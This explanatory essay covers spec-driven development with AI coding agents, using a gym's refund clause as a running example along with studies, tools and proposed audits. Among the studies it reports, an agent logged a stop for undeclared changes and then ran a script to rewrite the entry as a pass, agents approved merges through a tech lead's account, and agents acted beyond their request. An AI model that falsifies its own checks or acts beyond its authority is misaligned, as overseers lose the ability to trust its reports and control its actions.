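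The owner may also decide to keep behaviour that began as a mistake. Eisele argues that behaviour that has stayed the same for three years can become a contract in practice, because users and connected systems rely on it. If the gym has paid refunds up to 12 hours ahead for that long, members have planned around it, and a sudden correction would feel like a new, harsher rule. That is a good reason for the owner to change the clause, but an agent shouldn't make that choice, because the code doesn't show whether the gym can afford the refunds.

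For the disagreement between 24 and 48 hours, the history contains the owner's message from June, "make it 48". The developer shows it to the owner along with the case of the member who cancelled 30 hours ahead. If the owner still wants 48 hours, the clause changes that day, and the tests and help page are then updated to match. If the owner replies that the message was only about a weekend workshop with a visiting instructor, the developer restores the 24-hour limit for ordinary classes and looks up the members who have wrongly been refused refunds since June.

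## Changing the specification and keeping people in charge of it

If the gym's owner confirms the 48-hour limit, someone has to rewrite clause 7a, probably an agent. Few specifications are literally human-written. Agents drafted them for nearly all of the 21 practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed. The practitioners supplied the intent and reviewed the result, and a few wrote the text themselves when especially unsure what they wanted. OpenAI's team also had an agent draft its first large instruction file.

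Many of the practitioners did not review the drafts closely.

| How they reviewed specifications | Toolmakers (8) | Tool users (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Read them in full | 4 | 3 |
| Read them in part or skimmed them | 1 | 6 |
| Left the review mainly to agents | 1 | 4 |
| Not classified | 2 | 0 |

Ten of the 21 practitioners approved a specification and then let agents build from it with little supervision. Six of those ten had read only part of it or had left the review mainly to agents, so they gave up much of their control at the one point where their workflow required them to make a decision. The practitioners who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed specifications together, so workplace custom may explain the differences just as well as personal diligence.

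Sometimes the existing code also shapes the specification. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a case study by Abenhaim in which an agent wrote a specification for a production codebase of 717,725 lines. The specification then went through 14 rounds of refinement against the code. Such rounds can reveal that a plan won't fit the program, but in each one the program's current behaviour can also end up in the specification as if someone had asked for it.

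### Traces of review in public repositories

In the 266 repositories that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, 98.3% of the specification files with a recorded history had a single author. This is largely because 81.5% of the files had only one recorded commit, and therefore only one author. Of the files with several commits, about 9% had more than one author. In 63% of the repositories, only one person had ever changed a specification.

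Comments were also rare. The researchers found 1,731 on particular lines of specifications, and bots wrote 68.5% of them. People wrote the other 545, mostly as replies. Only 112 of the human comments started a discussion, and these came from 31 repositories.

These traces can't show how carefully anyone read. A team may discuss a specification in a meeting or a chat, and a careful reader who agrees with every clause leaves no comment. The author's name on a commit doesn't show whether that person or an agent wrote the text. The figures do show that a second person rarely left a trace on a specification in these projects.

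### Writing, approving and understanding

A person can approve a text without having written it, and can approve it without understanding it.

The person in charge of a specification can have authority over it without writing the text. Civil servants draft laws that parliaments adopt, and those laws still carry parliament's authority. Likewise, if an agent proposes "48 hours" and the owner thinks about it and agrees, the rule is the owner's.

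Approval is necessary, because without it nobody entitled to decide has decided, but it isn't sufficient. Courts usually hold people to contracts they signed without reading, because the other party relied on the signature. A specification, by contrast, is meant to let the owner control what agents build. If the owner approves clause 7a without reading it, the agents know which text to follow, but that text is another agent's guess.

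The owner therefore also has to understand how the clause will affect members and instructors, but doesn't need to understand the program.

Writing is still a good way to reach that understanding. Nine of the 21 practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that working on a specification had made their intentions clearer, or that an agent's draft had exposed gaps in them. One read each draft asking, "is that what I want?" But Agarwal and colleagues warn that delegating the review to an agent removes the one point at which a person decides what the system should do. An agent can check whether clauses 7a and 7b contradict each other, but it can't tell from the text whether the owner wants to refuse refunds to people who cancel two days ahead.

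People may only need to read the parts of a specification that express what they want. One toolmaker identified these as the problem statement, the key decisions and the acceptance criteria, and said much of the rest is background for the agent. The interviews give some support for concentrating on the acceptance criteria. Of the eleven practitioners who personally set or checked these criteria or the tests, two described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. The groups are small and may differ in other ways, and finding verification easy does not necessarily mean having fewer defects.

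### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem in automated industrial processes. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator may also have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains that this is hard because unskilled monitors would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

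A developer who no longer writes code is at risk of this, because the skills needed to review code come largely from writing it. The gym's owner is at less risk, because instructors complain to the owner about empty places and members complain about refunds, whoever drafted the clause. Running the gym keeps the owner's knowledge of such problems current, which is a good reason to ask the owner about refunds and not about code. It helps less with a clause on how long to store payment data, where the owner may need legal advice.

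Even a knowledgeable person may accept a draft too readily. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", ways of making people think analytically when an AI helps them decide. These reduced overreliance on the AI significantly more than simple explanations of its recommendations did. But people tended to perform better with the systems they trusted and liked less. The benefit was greater for people who tend to enjoy demanding thinking.

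Agarwal and colleagues suggest that reading the specification can serve as the forcing step. This step is weak, because an owner can scroll to the end and click "approve" without reading. A stronger version would ask the owner what should happen to the member who cancels 30 hours ahead, and only then show the agent's clause. The experiment did not involve specifications, so this is an extrapolation. People may also find such questions annoying, so it makes sense to save them for clauses where a mistake would be serious.

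The owner's sense of having understood is unreliable. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) cites research by Shaw and Nave in which adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong.

### Changing the refund clause

The owner's request in June, "make it 48", could have gone through these steps:

1. An agent drafts the new clause 7a as a separate proposal and leaves the approved page alone.
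2. A script shows every difference between the proposal and the approved page. The agent lists concrete cases that the two versions treat differently.
3. The agent asks the owner for the reason and records the answer in the owner's words.
4. The owner approves the exact wording. The script puts it on the page and stores its fingerprint and the date.
5. Agents update the tests, the program, the help page and the email, using the trace links.
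6. A person tries the listed cases in the running program and reads the help page and the email. The script confirms that the page still has the approved wording.

OpenSpec's *Concepts* describes a convenient format for the proposal. Each change has its own folder, with a file that lists requirements as added, modified or removed. In one example, an idle user is logged out after 15 minutes, with the note "(Previously: 30 minutes)". A reviewer can see the change without rereading the whole specification.

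The comparison in step 2 is necessary even with the note, because OpenSpec replaces the old requirement entirely when it merges a modified one. If the agent's new clause 7a omitted the sentence about the gym's local time, the merge would delete that rule, and a note reading "Previously: 24 hours" would not reveal the loss. If two proposals change clause 7a, the script should repeat the comparison just before the owner approves the later one.

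Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools show revisions of acceptance criteria in this before-and-after form. For a class at 18:00 on Tuesday, the owner might see:

| The member cancels | Present clause | Proposed clause |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday at 18:00 | Full refund | Full refund |
| Sunday at 18:01 | Full refund | No refund |
| Monday at 18:00 | Full refund | No refund |
| Monday at 18:01 | No refund | No refund |
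| Monday at 12:05, having booked at 12:00 | Full refund | No refund |

The owner might be surprised by the last row, which means that anyone who books less than 48 hours ahead could never get a refund, even after noticing a mistake five minutes later. The owner may want to allow an hour to undo a booking. To avoid changing the terms for members who booked under the 24-hour rule and haven't attended their class yet, the owner could apply the new limit only to bookings made from 1 July.

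The proposal should also list what must stay the same. According to Kiro's *Best practices*, Kiro's specifications for bug fixes do this with sentences that state what the system "SHALL CONTINUE TO" do, and Kiro generates tests from these sentences. For the gym, one such sentence would be "When the gym cancels a class, the system SHALL CONTINUE TO give members a full refund."

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters. OpenSpec's main specifications describe how the system currently behaves, and the tool merges a change into them when the user archives it, normally after implementation. Until then, an agent writing the cancellation email could still find the old 24-hour rule there. If the gym first puts the approved wording on its page, with the starting date, the page will always match the owner's decision, even if the program briefly doesn't.

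### Urgent fixes

People won't always follow six steps. One practitioner interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said that for an urgent repair to a live system, "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow".

Some repairs don't need a new clause. If the program starts paying every refund twice on a Saturday night, clause 7a already makes that a fault, so the developer can fix the code at once and add a test. But if the developer can't find the cause and switches off all refunds until Monday, they are knowingly breaking clause 7a. They should tell the owner and put a note beside the clause with a name, a reason and an end date. Without the note, another agent might read the clause and switch refunds back on, or read the program and write on the help page that the gym doesn't give refunds.

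Kiro's documentation says that a quick fix in chat is fine for typos, simple logic errors and well-understood one-line changes. By that test, a developer could change 24 to 48 in the code without updating the specification, because the change may take only one line. A safer test is whether the change would give anyone a different result from the one specified.

*Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes a case in which the code changed before the written record did. Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, had built a tool that links a project's goals, decisions, code and tests. In one evening of AI-assisted work, she made more than 20 commits to the tool and recorded none of the decisions in the tool's map of its own project. The next day, an AI-assisted check compared the commits with the map. The first item on its list was her decision to give each student team a separate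 site and database. An older decision record that contradicted this was still marked as accepted, so a new collaborator would have read the opposite of what the code did.

The check prompted Storey for her decision, her reasons and the alternatives she had considered, and left her to write the missing record. Some days later she answered, wrote a new record and marked the old one as deferred. She found the work tedious, but it helped her get back into the project some weeks later. This is one person's experience with her own tool, and she has not yet compared the method with having an AI write the records. Still, it would suit the gym's Saturday repair, where an agent could find the undocumented change and a person could supply the reason. The person should do this soon after the repair, because Storey also argues that an intention can be difficult or impossible to recover later.

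### Who may edit and approve

Spec-driven tools differ in whether they ask for approval. OpenSpec does not require any. Two less common tools, Conductor and MoAI-ADK, ask for approval of the specification before implementation. In Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, the user reviews the requirements, adds missing cases and confirms them before Kiro generates a design. But Kiro also has a Quick Spec mode that, according to Kiro's *Specs*, produces the requirements, design and tasks "without approval gates". Kiro recommends this mode to, among others, people who rarely edit the requirements in the standard process. That is reasonable for a prototype, but some of these people may make few edits because they don't read the requirements often.

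These tools require approval from whoever is using them, but that person may not have the authority to decide. For example, a developer at the gym can press Kiro's approval button without asking the owner about refunds.

Agarwal and colleagues found team review only in organisations, and it took a different form in each. In one, requirements engineers and stakeholders reviewed the specification. In others, a more senior engineer reviewed it, several people reviewed it section by section, or a technical lead approved it. A toolmaker also described whole teams reviewing specifications like formal proposals. Each arrangement was reported only once, and these reports don't show which works best.

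At the gym, anyone should be able to propose a change, including agents, staff and the developer, but only the owner should approve changes to clauses. The developer can approve lines that only describe the code. The instruction file needs similar protection because it contains the rule that agents must report conflicts with clauses, not resolve them. An agent that could delete that rule could weaken the protection of every clause.

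GitHub can enforce part of this. A CODEOWNERS file lists who is responsible for particular files, and a project can require their approval before anyone merges a change to those files. The agent needs its own account with limited rights, because nobody can tell its actions from the owner's if it works through the owner's account. If the owner doesn't use GitHub, the developer can enter the approval and attach the owner's message. These measures prevent an agent from changing the clause unnoticed while tidying up other files, but they don't make anyone read it.

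### Living specs and change records

The proposal for the 48-hour limit is worth keeping because it records the reason, the cases and the date. But people and agents should look up the current rule in the living spec.

After OpenSpec merges a finished change into the main specification, it moves the change's folder, including the proposal and design, to a dated archive.

Kiro keeps one specification for each feature and leaves its history to version control. In the usual workflow, people change the requirements first, and Kiro then updates the design and the tasks to match. In its Design-First workflow, the user changes the architecture first, then asks Kiro to validate and regenerate the requirements so that they remain feasible. For the gym, a redesign of the payment code could lead Kiro to rewrite the refund rule, so the owner should treat the regenerated requirements as a proposal.

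GitHub's Spec Kit starts a new specification for every change, although GitHub promised "living, executable artifacts that evolve with the project" in its launch post. GitHub did not explain the options for maintaining old specifications in the toolkit's documentation until June 2026. A team can keep `spec.md` as what GitHub calls a "living contract", but the first `spec.md` covers only the new change, so the team still lacks a description of the rest of an existing system.

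Overall, 81.5% of specification files have only one recorded commit, which might suggest that hardly anyone maintains them, but the share varies greatly by type of file.

| Kind of specification | Files with one recorded commit |
|---|---|
| OpenSpec, living specs | 47% |
| OpenSpec, changes in progress | 84% |
| OpenSpec, archived changes | 95% |
| Spec Kit | 74% |
| Kiro | 74% |
| Conductor | 92% |
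| MoAI-ADK | 22% |

Archived changes make up just over half of all the files, and nobody is supposed to revise them. The researchers also looked up commits by each file's current location, which lowers the counts because OpenSpec moves every completed change to the archive. A proposal revised five times before the move can appear to have one commit. Developers who combine several commits into one before merging also hide revisions. Many of the files were only months old, so there had been little time to revise them.

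Excluding the archived changes, about two-thirds of the files had one recorded commit. In the first row, which is the best evidence on living specs, 47% of files had one commit and 30% had three or more. Some people do maintain their specs, but commit counts don't measure how many specs are out of date, because a file with one commit may still be correct and a second commit may only fix a typo. Most of the MoAI-ADK files came from the vendor's own repository, so its low figure is weak evidence about other users.

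Agents that can search an archive can more easily mistake an old decision for the current one. The OpenSpec repositories in the sample contained 19,067 archived changes and 6,644 living specs, almost three to one. If the gym had a similar mix, an agent that searched for "refund" might find the current 48-hour rule beside several old proposals, including the one that set the limit at 24 hours. Agarwal and colleagues note that an agent's context typically draws only on the files in the current working copy, so keeping old records only in version control history hides them from most agents. It also hides them from most developers, who rarely read old commits.

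The researchers recommend making living specs easy for agents to read and keeping change records available to developers who investigate past decisions. The gym could store its archive outside the folders that agents search. If that isn't practical, a script can add a line such as "Replaced by clause 7a on 1 July" to the top of each old proposal.

### What the text cannot hold

A living spec leaves out most of how people arrived at it. In *A rational design process*, Parnas and Clements (1986) argued that nobody will successfully design a real product by deriving the program step by step from precise requirements. They still advised designers to try, and to write the documentation as if they had succeeded. They wrote that if designers keep all the documents up to date, the result looks like a fully rational process and is worth much more than documentation written as an afterthought. Agarwal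 and colleagues explain that designers should also record the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.

After the change, clause 7a will state the 48 hours and a reason for it, as if the owner had decided both in advance. It won't mention the June chat or the weeks when the program didn't match the specification. A developer who needs the rule is better off without that history, and anyone who wants it can find it in the change record.

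Agents can do this kind of tidying with almost no effort, which is a problem when they don't know the real reason for a decision. Parnas and Clements were advising designers who had made the decisions themselves. An agent that has to explain the 48-hour limit can write something sensible about instructors' schedules, whether or not the owner ever considered them. It is better to leave the reason blank, because someone will notice the gap and ask.

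Even an honest and complete text doesn't give its readers the understanding its makers had. Storey describes a team of students who built a product, probably too quickly. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking unexpected parts of the product. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together.

Storey separates two problems in this story. Intent debt is the lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system. She connects cognitive debt with the work of the computer scientist Peter Naur, who described programming in 1985 as building a theory. Naur thought the main result of programmers' work was their theory of how the program works and why it suits its purpose, and that documents could not fully convey this theory.

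A specification can reduce intent debt, and without one a team will struggle to rebuild its understanding. But producing more text doesn't repair cognitive debt. Storey warns that when nobody works through AI-generated explanations, a team only appears to understand, and its loss of understanding becomes harder to detect. She recommends that developers explain to one another code they did not write. One sign of trouble is a change that produces an unexpected result. The gym's owner can check for this without reading code by predicting what the program will do in a few cases and then trying them.

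Suppose the owner sells the gym. The buyer gets the twelve clauses, their reasons and the archive, and agents will keep following the text. But the buyer doesn't know which instructors would leave if the limit fell to 12 hours, or which rules the previous owner meant to drop. The buyer can still use the clauses to determine whether the program has a fault. To decide whether the rules are right, the buyer has to talk to the instructors, work through the cases and approve or change each clause.

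## Judging whether the specification still governs and is worth its cost

The gym's buyer inherits the twelve clauses and the work of keeping them current. Agents could also build the program from a few sentences in a chat, so whether that work is worth doing depends on whether a specification gives better results than prompting and whether people at the gym still use this one.

### Results so far

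The most direct test is to build the same program with and without a specification. InfoQ's study of banking programs, which found that reviewers with a specification caught no more mistakes, also included this test. A weak model had to build a banking service that obeyed 20 rules. Its pass rate was 23.8% both when it went straight to the code and when a single prompt asked for a specification followed by the code. The rate rose to 45% when the model wrote the specification and then built from it in a separate step. A strong model, which already did very well, gained only about two points.

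This is weak evidence. The sample size was four, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 18% of the time. The two-step method also ran the model twice, so the extra pass may have helped more than the specification. The study's author designed the approach under test. The model also wrote the specification, so the result provides little evidence about specifications that people have approved.

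Evidence from whole projects is observational. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) scored the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 open-source projects on ten qualities, such as whether each requirement was unambiguous and could be checked. They compared the best-scoring third of the projects with the worst-scoring third. In the table, complexity is the number of separate paths through the code.

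| Median for each group | Lowest scores | Middle | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 161.7 | 137.2 |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

Despite the large drop in bug fixes, a scanning tool found about as many bugs in the best group as in the worst. The middle group did no better than the lowest on bug fixes, and had more bugs and vulnerabilities. The share of bug-fix commits can also fall simply because commits that edit a specification add to the total without fixing a bug. Across all the projects, the correlations with code quality and bug fixes were weak, at about 0.2 or less.

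The best-scoring projects also had four times as many contributors. Claudino and colleagues point out that larger teams may invest more in their specifications, and they present the associations as ideas for further testing. Every project in the sample used specifications, so the study compares good specifications with poor ones rather than with having none. The researchers derived their 40 recommended practices from the best-scoring projects afterwards, so the figures don't test whether adopting those practices helps.

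Hill (2026) studied a much larger sample, 88,052 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from 119 open-source projects, to find out whether spec-driven development reduces defects. But according to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identified spec-driven development by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or a structured description. A developer who links a bug report to a repair would show one of these signs without having any specification like the gym's, so the study covers well-documented changes in general. The other studies that Agarwal and colleagues list are small, including a course with 14 students and a study of one workflow in four projects.

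In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom examined the logs of nine pieces of work in seven projects, some of them books and research papers. The user had to approve each stage before the next began. After each block of tasks, the agent in charge checked for changes to files not declared in the tasks, and it was instructed to stop if it found any. The agents finished 288 of 581 planned tasks and five of the nine pieces of work, although two others were still in progress.

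The agent in charge reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, but the check stopped the work in only four of those cases. On one occasion, the agent logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The entry survived only because the script edited the wrong line. Nine of the 11 cases involved cloud-storage software or changes Abdo and Brom had requested or authorised, so few came from agents exceeding their tasks. Still, the agent was judging its own compliance, and it usually decided to continue. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, ran all the projects and had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the approvals improved the results.

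*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026), the full account of the 717,725-line case, describes the largest single change. The program was a coding tool, and much of it relied on a panel staying open while the AI was answering. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close and reopen the panel without losing anything. An agent wrote the specification and corrected it about 85 times while checking it against the existing code. It then changed 189 files and made 116 more corrections in 17 rounds of checking the code against the specification. A person ran the program only after those rounds.

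The new behaviour worked, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions. The change took three days and cost 2,430 dollars. Thirty sessions are enough to rule out frequent bugs but not occasional ones. If one session in twenty had a bug, there would still be about a 21% chance of seeing none in thirty. Abenhaïm's company makes the agent, and nobody attempted the same change without a specification.

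Abenhaïm only skimmed the first version of the specification, and the final version was 55 pages long. The specification seems to have kept a very large change consistent, but people decided little of its content after the original request. A specification can therefore be useful to an agent without giving anyone much control over the result.

### What practitioners pay and gain

A team that compared spec-driven development with direct prompting reported on Reddit that the spec-driven approach typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." This is one team's estimate, but it fits Agarwal and colleagues' interviews, in which people described spending more on planning in return for less rework. One complained that 80% of the tokens went on planning. Those who reported savings were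 referring to avoided rework rather than lower bills.

The practitioners who found agents more reliable with a specification said they debugged less and could give agents longer tasks with less supervision, although one interviewee attributed most of the improvement to better models. Another thought direct prompting worked far better than detailed plans. Some doubted that they delivered any faster, since checking the code took as many hours as before.

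Some toolmakers found a concise specification less tiring to review than code, but several users struggled with long specifications written by agents. Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) describes rebuilding one feature of a hobby app and running into "a sea of markdown documents", long waits and unexpected friction.

Some of the token cost is avoidable. In three of Abdo and Brom's projects, a reviewing agent used 75.3% of its tokens on repeat reviews that the workflow did not require. Of these 51 repeat reviews, 30 followed a review that reported no problem serious enough to block the work, and only six of those 30 found one.

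A rough calculation shows when a specification saves time overall. Suppose an agent could build a change to the gym's refunds in 30 minutes from a prompt, or in an hour from a specification, and a mistake would take five hours to repair. The extra half hour is a tenth of the repair time, so the specification saves time if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than ten percentage points. It can't save time on a change to the colour of a button, because it would add more than the two minutes a repair takes. The calculation leaves out token costs, which favour prompting, and the specification's usefulness to whoever changes the refunds next, which favours writing one.

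This may be why practitioners mostly skip specifications for bugs, small changes and throwaway scripts. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 82.0% of the specifications in their sample of public projects describe new features.

In September 2026, Microsoft gave a more favourable account of its own use of spec-driven development. Its internal IT organisation adopted the method after noticing that faster individual developers did not make teams faster. Product managers now own the specifications, and teams agree on a "constitution" of shared technical and security rules before writing them. Staff learned to split large requirements into several small specifications, which are easier to review. Microsoft lists measurability among the method's strengths but gives no measurements. It also owns GitHub, which makes the Spec Kit tool that these teams use.

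Microsoft's developers said they got the most value once everybody had to work this way. That can be compatible with the selective use that practitioners described, because a team can require the practice for only some changes. None of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed described such a rule, and each set a personal threshold instead. The gym could require a clause for every change to what members pay or receive, and for no other changes.

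### Is it the text or the thinking?

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that specifications may help mainly because developers work out their goals before handing over a task, and less because the agent has the text. If so, a planning session would help nearly as much if everyone threw away the notes. The gym's owner might realise while drafting clause 7a that time zones matter, and could then just mention it in the chat.

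The InfoQ study tested a version of this idea in which the model did the thinking. Two strong assistants wrote small programs for ten families of tasks. Their pass rate was 59% when they went straight to the code, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they reasoned about unusual cases without writing a specification. Chance could explain the gap between the last two. On easy tasks, the specification seems to have helped by making the model think. But more thinking by a model can't reveal a choice that only the gym's owner can make.

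*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which developers used ChatGPT-4o to write small programs, which hidden tests then checked. Two of the groups wrote out their requirements before coding, which changed both what they had thought about and what they had on paper. The researchers therefore attribute their results to "explicit specification work", including planning and reflection, and not to the wording alone.

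There is also evidence that the text itself matters. In a pilot by Qu and colleagues, which Abdo and Brom cite, an agent attempted 76 pairs of tasks. It never acted outside the request when the prompt ended with a statement of what it was and wasn't authorised to do, but it did so in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed only that statement. Nobody had thought harder about one version than the other, so the words made the difference. This result concerns limits on an agent's actions, though, not the correctness of its code.

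Agarwal and colleagues propose a comparison that would separate the two explanations. Developers would do the same tasks, with several versions of the models, under three conditions:

- They write a specification and give it to the agent.
- They write a specification, but the agent doesn't receive it.
- They write no specification.

Suppose the resulting programs pass hidden tests 80% of the time when the agent is given the specification, 75% when the specification is written but the agent never sees it, and 60% when none is written. Writing the specification would then have added 15 points, and giving it to the agent only five more. If the rates were 80%, 62% and 60%, giving it to the agent would account for 18 of the 20 points gained.

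In such an experiment, developers whose agent doesn't receive the specification would still have to prompt it, and some might retype the whole text from memory, so researchers would need to compare the prompts. Developers who write no specification should get the same total time as the others. The tasks should also include choices that nobody could guess, like the gym's 24 hours, because otherwise the specification would add little.

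The experiment would also have to be large. Researchers would need about 150 independent attempts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 60% and 75%, and about 1,100 for a difference between 75% and 80%. Small trials are therefore likely to miss a modest benefit from the text.

The gym would have a reason to keep the specification even if it added nothing on the first day. A developer who has just written clause 7a remembers the time-zone rule, but a different developer a year later won't know it. A second stage could test this by having new people change the finished programs and giving only half of those people the original specification.

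### Four audits

The buyer could use four small audits to check whether the twelve clauses still govern this program, which these studies can't show. The audits are untested proposals, and the figures in them are invented.

For the first audit, the auditor finds the last 40 changes in the project's history that gave a member or an employee a different result. Tidying doesn't count, and neither do repairs that restore what a clause already requires. If 26 of the 40 began with an approved edit to a clause, the share is 65%. The auditor should also check that a person gave each approval. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Manji of a financial technology startup that had begun to require review by someone other than the author. In 71 of the 263 merges that followed, the only approval came from an agent using the tech lead's account.

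The 14 changes that bypassed the specification are more informative than the percentage. If most started as chat requests, the approval process is probably too slow, or staff don't know about it. If agents made them without being asked, the tests and permissions are too weak. If they were urgent repairs, people are forgetting to update the clauses afterwards.

The second audit tests whether editing the specification changes the code and documents that depend on it. In a separate copy of the project, the owner changes one clause and agents carry out the change in the usual way. An odd value, such as 31 hours in clause 7a, works best because it is easy to search for. Suppose seven artifacts depend on that clause: two program files, two tests, the help page, the cancellation email and the reminder. If only five change to 31, the auditor looks at why the other two did not. An artifact that is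 missing from the trace table needs a link there. If the table lists the artifact but the agent ignored it, the agent's instructions or checks need repair. If staff have been editing the help page by hand, the page has become a competing source for the rule. If none of the artifacts change, the clause describes the program but does not control it.

The auditor should also look for unwanted changes. If the limit becomes 31 hours but the program also starts using the phone's clock, the agent is rewriting too much of the code.

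In the third audit, the team deletes one component from a copy of the project and has a fresh agent rebuild it. The agent receives the specification and a description of how the component connects to the rest of the program, but not the old code or its tests. The team then counts the acceptance criteria that the new component fails, and repeats the exercise a few times with at least two models. Someone has to read the failures before counting them, because several may have the same cause.

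Suppose the refund component fails 3 of 20 criteria. The agent is at fault if the relevant clauses clearly state the right behaviour, but the specification has a gap if they are vague or don't cover the case. If the component passes all 20 criteria but treats some of last year's cancellations differently from the old program, the old code contains decisions that nobody has written down, and the owner has to say which of them matter. A team that never intends to regenerate its code can accept a poor score here, but it should know that deleting the code would lose those decisions.

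The fourth audit checks whether a person can still use the text to understand the system. Someone who did not write the clauses, perhaps a new receptionist, reads them and predicts what will happen in 20 cases. The cases should come from real bookings and complaints, because an author who invents them will tend to choose ones that the text covers. The receptionist must be free to answer "I can't tell". Otherwise, someone who knows 12 answers and guesses "refund" or "no refund" for the other eight will get about 16 right, which overstates how well they can predict the system's behavior from the text.

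The auditor then runs the cases in the program and asks the owner what should happen in each.

| Result for a case | What it points to |
|---|---|
| The receptionist can't tell | The clause leaves something out, or is too hard to understand |
| The receptionist misreads a clause that the owner and the program both follow | The wording needs repair |
| The receptionist and the owner agree, but the program does something else | The agent misread the clause, or someone changed the program later |
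| The receptionist and the program agree, but the owner wants something else | The clause is wrong, or the owner has changed their mind |

The last row is especially valuable because a comparison between the text and the code would have found nothing wrong.

### Choosing what should have authority

Thoughtworks' *GitHub Spec Kit* (2026) reports that some software teams rely on steadily improving agents and use little structure, while others prefer defined workflows and detailed specifications. The strong model's two-point gain suggests that better agents weaken one argument for specifications. But even a perfect agent can't know whether the gym's owner wants 24 hours or 48, so there is still reason to record such choices.

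A spec-anchored arrangement, in which people keep the specification and change it before the code, is therefore most worthwhile for rules that somebody has chosen and that would cause serious problems if implemented wrongly. InfoQ recommends it for regulated, long-lived systems in which many constraints have to stay consistent. It is even more worthwhile when several people give agents instructions, or when the system will outlast the people who commissioned it. The specification can cover only part of the program. The gym could keep clauses on refunds, payments and personal data but none on the timetable's layout.

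For a prototype, a one-off script, or a task that an agent reliably gets right, the developer can spend ten minutes working out what should happen, put two or three acceptance criteria in the prompt, and keep no specification afterwards. This preserves most of any benefit of thinking the task through. If the prototype turns into a real service, somebody should write down the important decisions before a second person starts changing it.

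The code should have authority over descriptions of itself, such as which file calculates refunds, and when the goal is to preserve what a program already does. If thousands of programs depend on a charting library, their developers want its exact behaviour preserved, and a short text can't capture that behaviour. An old system without a specification is similar at first, because its code is the best available record of what users rely on. The team can write a clause for each rule, with the owner's approval, when somebody next needs to change that rule.

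A specification can also lose its authority gradually. If the share of changes that begin with one of its clauses stays low even after the buyer has simplified the approval process, the specification no longer governs, and agents that still treat it as binding will build from old rules. The buyer should then cut it down to the clauses people still consult and mark the rest as historical.
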